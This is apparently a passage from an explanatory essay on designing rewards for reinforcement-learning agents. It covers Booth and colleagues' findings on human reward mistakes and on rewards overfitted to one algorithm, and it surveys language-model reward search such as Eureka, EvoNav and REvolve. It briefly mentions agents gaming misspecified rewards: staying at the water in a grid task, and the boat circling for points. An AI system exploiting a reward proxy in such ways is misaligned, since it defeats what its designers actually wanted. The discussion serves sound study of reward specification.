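The reward looks sensible because it is highest when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and keep drinking. By a rough calculation, an agent at the water earns 0.3 on about nine steps in ten and −1 on the tenth, or 0.17 per step. Suppose instead that a thirsty agent walks nine steps from the food to the water, walks back without getting thirsty again, and eats for ten steps. Even with that luck, it earns −9 + 2.7 + 10 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or only 0.13 per step.

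Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each situation was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. The bicycle's reward also failed to account for accumulation. 97% of participants added hints to the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

The study used one small puzzle and gave participants an hour, much less time than engineers spend on a record-setting system. Engineers can also watch for strange behaviour over months of training. But the participants chose only four numbers, and a reward with 21 items allows many more mistakes.

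### A reward that suits one algorithm

Even a reward that states the task correctly may work well with only one algorithm. Booth and colleagues call such a reward overfitted if another reward does worse with that algorithm but better across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

To measure this, they trained agents in the same grid on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, which means the rankings put fewer than 54% of pairs of rewards in the same order. When they changed the learning rate, which controls how much each experience alters the agent's estimates, the correlation was 0.11.

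The researchers also tested 107 of the participants' rewards with four algorithms. How well a reward worked with one algorithm was at most weakly correlated with how well it worked with another, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, an agent trained with DDQN was free of hunger for about 46 steps per episode, while an agent trained with A2C almost never ate.

The discount results have a simpler explanation than overfitting: the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did in the boat race. At 0.5, the lowest value tested, food nine steps away keeps only 0.2% of its value. This explanation does not apply to the learning rate results, because the learning rate affects how an agent learns but not which policy is best.

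Participants' choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 people whose rewards could be tested for this, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is harsh because participants had to make only one algorithm work, but the same is usually true of researchers who develop a new algorithm.

Some invented scores show how this can distort a comparison:

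| Algorithm | Score with a reward tuned for A | Score with a reward tuned for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 85 |

Using the same reward for two algorithms favours the one the reward was designed for, even though the comparison looks fair. If algorithm A's inventors tuned the reward for A and gave the same reward to B, they would report that A won by 80 to 50. If B's inventors tuned the reward for B instead, they could just as honestly report that B won by 85 to 45.

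Experiments that remove part of an algorithm have the same weakness. Wurman and colleagues found that Sophy would not have beaten the best human time on Maggiore without one of their improvements to the learning algorithm. This suggests that much of the result came from the algorithm, though the difference might have been smaller if they had tuned the reward for the simpler algorithm.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One specifies the task and is used to score the algorithms, while the other is a setting that engineers may adjust for each algorithm. For a fair comparison, each algorithm would also need a similar amount of tuning.

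### Rewards written by language models

A program can also do the trial and error. *Eureka* (2023) introduced a method that works as follows:

1. People supply a description of the task, the environment's code and a fitness function, which scores how well an agent performs.
2. A language model writes several candidate rewards as computer code.
3. The program trains an agent on each reward and scores it with the fitness function.
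4. The language model receives the best reward with feedback on its results, then writes new candidates.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program returns the reward with the highest score.

Later methods change how the search works. *R²E* (2026) assigns different roles to parallel searches so that they explore different designs. It also describes another method, RF-Agent, which searches a tree of possible rewards. *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation. To reduce the amount of training, it screens candidates on recorded journeys, uses a lightweight model to test those that pass, and runs full training only with the most promising. Researchers have also returned to Sophy's game. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper called *Automated reward design for Gran Turismo*.

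If these methods work reliably, a good result will depend less on an engineer's skill at choosing weights. The methods could also make comparisons fairer, because researchers could give every algorithm the same budget for automated reward design. But an automated search, like a person, can overfit to an algorithm if it tests candidate rewards with only that one.

### Who chooses the measure

Eureka automates the hints, but it still needs to be given a fitness function that defines success. If OpenAI had run Eureka with the boat game's points as the fitness function, the search would have favoured rewards that taught the boat to circle, and nobody would have been watching to reject them. EvoNav's early tests are also proxies, so they may underrate a reward that would have trained an excellent robot and eliminate it before the final stage.

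Automation still makes the designer's job easier, because a fitness function only has to be accurate, while a training reward also has to be easy to learn from. Whether a robot reached the door is a poor training signal for a robot that never gets there, but a good way to choose between robots that sometimes do. For Dota 2, the fitness function could be the share of games won.

Racing etiquette has no such measure, so an automated search for Sophy's reward would still need the stewards' opinions. *REvolve* (2025), a successor to Eureka cited in *WATERFALL* (2026), uses human feedback for a similar purpose, combining it with language models to improve rewards.

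Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, argues that rewards have always come from people, even in Go. Human rules leave a few final positions unclear, so AlphaGo's designers had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply. KataGo's loss to an opponent that exploited computer scoring shows that such a choice can decide a game. Mathewson also considers letting rewards evolve without human designers. An evolutionary search would still need a fitness function, and people would have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was good.
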